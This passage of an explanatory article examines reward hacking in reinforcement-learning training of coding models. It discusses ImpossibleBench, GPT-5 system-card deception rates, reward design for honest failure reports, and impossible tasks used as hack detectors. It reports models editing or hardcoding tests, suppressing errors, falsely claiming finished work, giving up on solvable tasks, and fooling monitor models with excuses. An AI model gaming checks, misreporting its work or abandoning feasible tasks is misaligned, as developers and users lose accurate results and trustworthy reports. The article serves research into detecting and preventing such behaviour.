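A search that finds nothing doesn't prove an environment is safe. Each training step had about 25,000 rollouts, so 30 steps gave the model roughly 750,000 chances to find something the agent had missed.

The cleaning also deals mainly with leaked solutions, which differ from test gaming because a copied fix usually solves the issue. It doesn't prevent the other problems Xiaomi found in runs without a grader that compared the quality of passing patches. Training pressure to pass led those models to increasingly suppress errors, loosen validation and change settings specifically for the evaluation.

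Xiaomi's repairs can raise p as well. An auditing agent reviews four attempts at each task and flags the task if a failed attempt looks correct. Xiaomi then revises or removes tests that require something the task description doesn't mention. Such tests were common among the never-solved tasks in SWE-Gym, and repairing them gives the model a chance to earn the reward by solving the task.

Restricting access to the tests is simpler. On *ImpossibleBench* (2025), the benchmark with contradictory tests, hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing but also lowered scores on the original, solvable versions of its tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped models from editing them, but models could still hardcode answers. Read-only tests would help more with some models than others, because editing tests made up over 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder,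 while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

### Rewarding an honest report

On an impossible task, the best a model can do is report the problem. In the main *ImpossibleBench* experiment on SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks with contradictory tests, although the prompt told it to stop and identify any flawed test. The researchers then let models end a task immediately by submitting "flag_for_human_intervention". GPT-5's cheating fell to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, but the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The researchers describe the loss in performance on the original tasks as "relatively small".

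Leaving early also removes later chances to cheat, but that probably explains only a little of the drop in cheating. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate across all the models only from 33% to 38%.

This experiment changed the prompt and didn't train the models to use the exit. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained a model on tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks required network access the model didn't have, and others were too large for it to finish.

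On OpenAI's test of coding deception, 17% of GPT-5's responses were deceptive, compared with 47% for the older o3. Deceptive responses misrepresent what the model did or thought, for example by falsely claiming to have finished a task. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this training. Even with the training, GPT-5 cheated on more than half of the contradictory SWE-bench tasks when it had no formal exit. Learning to admit that a resource is missing may not carry over to tasks where a hack can still pass the tests.

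If a developer trains with GRPO, an honest report on an impossible task has to earn as much as a hack, because a partial reward can still teach the model to hack. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts report the problem and one hacks the tests. If both outcomes earn 1 point, all the rewards are identical and the hack gets no advantage. If a report earns only 0.5, the hack gets an advantage of 3.87 and each honest report gets −0.26. These advantages are the same as if the reports had earned nothing, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

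### Giving up on solvable tasks

Giving full reward for reporting failure creates a different risk, because a model that could earn it on every task would have no reason to solve any. The reward therefore has to depend on whether the task is really impossible, which the model may not be able to tell.

Suppose 10% of the tasks are impossible and look just like the others. A model that always reports failure earns an average of 0.1 points per task, while one that always tries earns 0.9 × p, where p is the fraction of possible tasks it solves. If p is below about 11%, the model would score higher by always reporting failure.

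GRPO is also slow to correct false reports. On a solvable task, a false report earns 0, the same as a failed attempt, so GRPO discourages it only if another attempt in the group succeeds. On a task with a 1% pass rate, another attempt succeeds in about 14% of groups with 16 rollouts. The model could therefore learn to give up on the hard tasks the developer wanted to keep.

False zeros would make this worse. In the earlier example of 200 tasks, half impossible and half with a 2% pass rate, 42% of the tasks with no success in 16 attempts were solvable. Rewarding reports on every task with no success would teach the model to give up on tasks it can sometimes solve. A developer can avoid this problem by using tasks they have deliberately made impossible. They could also train on both the altered and the original version of each task, so that reporting earns a reward only when the tests contain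 a contradiction.

OpenAI's results on short factual questions suggest that a model can avoid many wrong answers by declining to answer, while losing few correct ones. The small o4-mini model answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, which implies that it declined about half.

Coding tasks may be different, because a model can often make progress by continuing to work. A low deception rate doesn't show how often the model abandons tasks it could have finished. OpenAI also tracks unnecessary requests for confirmation, a related but milder problem, in its later system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. To measure giving up directly, a developer could count how often the model uses the exit on tasks with a known solution and sound tests.

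### Impossible tasks as hack detectors

A developer can also set unsolved tasks aside and have the model attempt them from time to time without updating its weights. Training then doesn't reinforce hacks on these tasks. If a task is certain to be impossible, every pass is a hack, so its pass rate is the hack rate.

Regularly testing the model on impossible tasks during training can reveal hacking early. Suppose a developer uses 100 such tasks and samples 16 attempts at each. If the model hacks once in 1,000 attempts, the developer has about an 80% chance of seeing at least one hack. If it hacks once in 100, the developer should see about 16. In a run with 256 rollouts per step, repeating this check every 100 steps adds about 6% more rollouts.

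The hack rate on these tasks may not match the rate in ordinary training. Models seem more likely to cheat after repeated failure, and the rate also depends heavily on the type of task. When *ImpossibleBench* changed one expected value in the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. A set of impossible tasks should therefore resemble the training tasks, and a rise in the hack rate is more informative than its level at any one time.

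Running a detector on the passing attempts also shows how many hacks it misses. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the hacks on the altered LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. They sometimes accepted a model's excuse that it had contradicted the task to preserve compatibility with older code. If a detector catches half of all hacks, raises no false alarms and flags 2% of rollouts, about 4% of rollouts are hacks.

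The developer first has to make sure that the tasks are impossible. *ImpossibleBench* used a language model to alter the tests, then ran them on both the original fix and the unchanged code. On SWE-bench, the researchers removed the tests that let either version pass, which were 8.8% of those with one changed value and 3.4% of those with a contradiction. They couldn't run the same check on LiveCodeBench because they had no standard solutions for it.

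A pass on a task that the model has merely never solved before is much weaker evidence of a hack. In the example of 200 tasks, the model failed all 16 attempts on about 172, and 72 of those were solvable. If it tries each of the 172 once more and hacks once in 1,000 attempts, the developer should expect about 1.4 honest passes and 0.2 hacks. If it hacks once in ten attempts, the developer should expect about 17 hacks and the same 1.4 honest passes. A new pass is therefore probably honest early in training, when hacks are rare, but may well be a hack later, when they are more common.

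Kimi-Dev's developers returned tasks to training while the model was still failing them. A developer worried about hacking could instead return a task only after the model passes it and hidden tests or a reference solution confirm the pass. This keeps broken tasks out, but the model gets no direct practice on a task until it has learned enough from other tasks to solve it.

*ImpossibleBench* tested finished models, so it doesn't show whether such an alarm would come early enough in a training run. The table below compares the four approaches with plain removal.

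| Option | What it needs | What it costs | How well tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays, hints and teacher solutions | An earlier success, a known solution or a stronger model | Extra computation and a risk of copying hacks | Several experiments found higher accuracy, in some cases clearly after the help ended; effect on hacking unknown |
| Repairing the environment | Repeated searches for exploits and checks of the tests | Work on every environment, plus audits during training | Xiaomi confirmed hacks in under 2% of rollouts, with no uncleaned comparison |
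| Rewarding honest reports | Tasks that are certainly impossible and a way to exit | The model may give up on solvable tasks | A prompted exit cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%; no isolated test of the training |
| Setting tasks aside as detectors | Confirmed impossible tasks and a reliable check for honest passes | About 6% more rollouts in the example, and delayed practice on hard tasks | Works on finished models; untested as an alarm during training |
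| Plain removal | A reliable estimate of the honest pass rate | Lost practice on false zeros, and loopholes in the remaining tasks | No direct test; an easier training set delayed hacking in one experiment |
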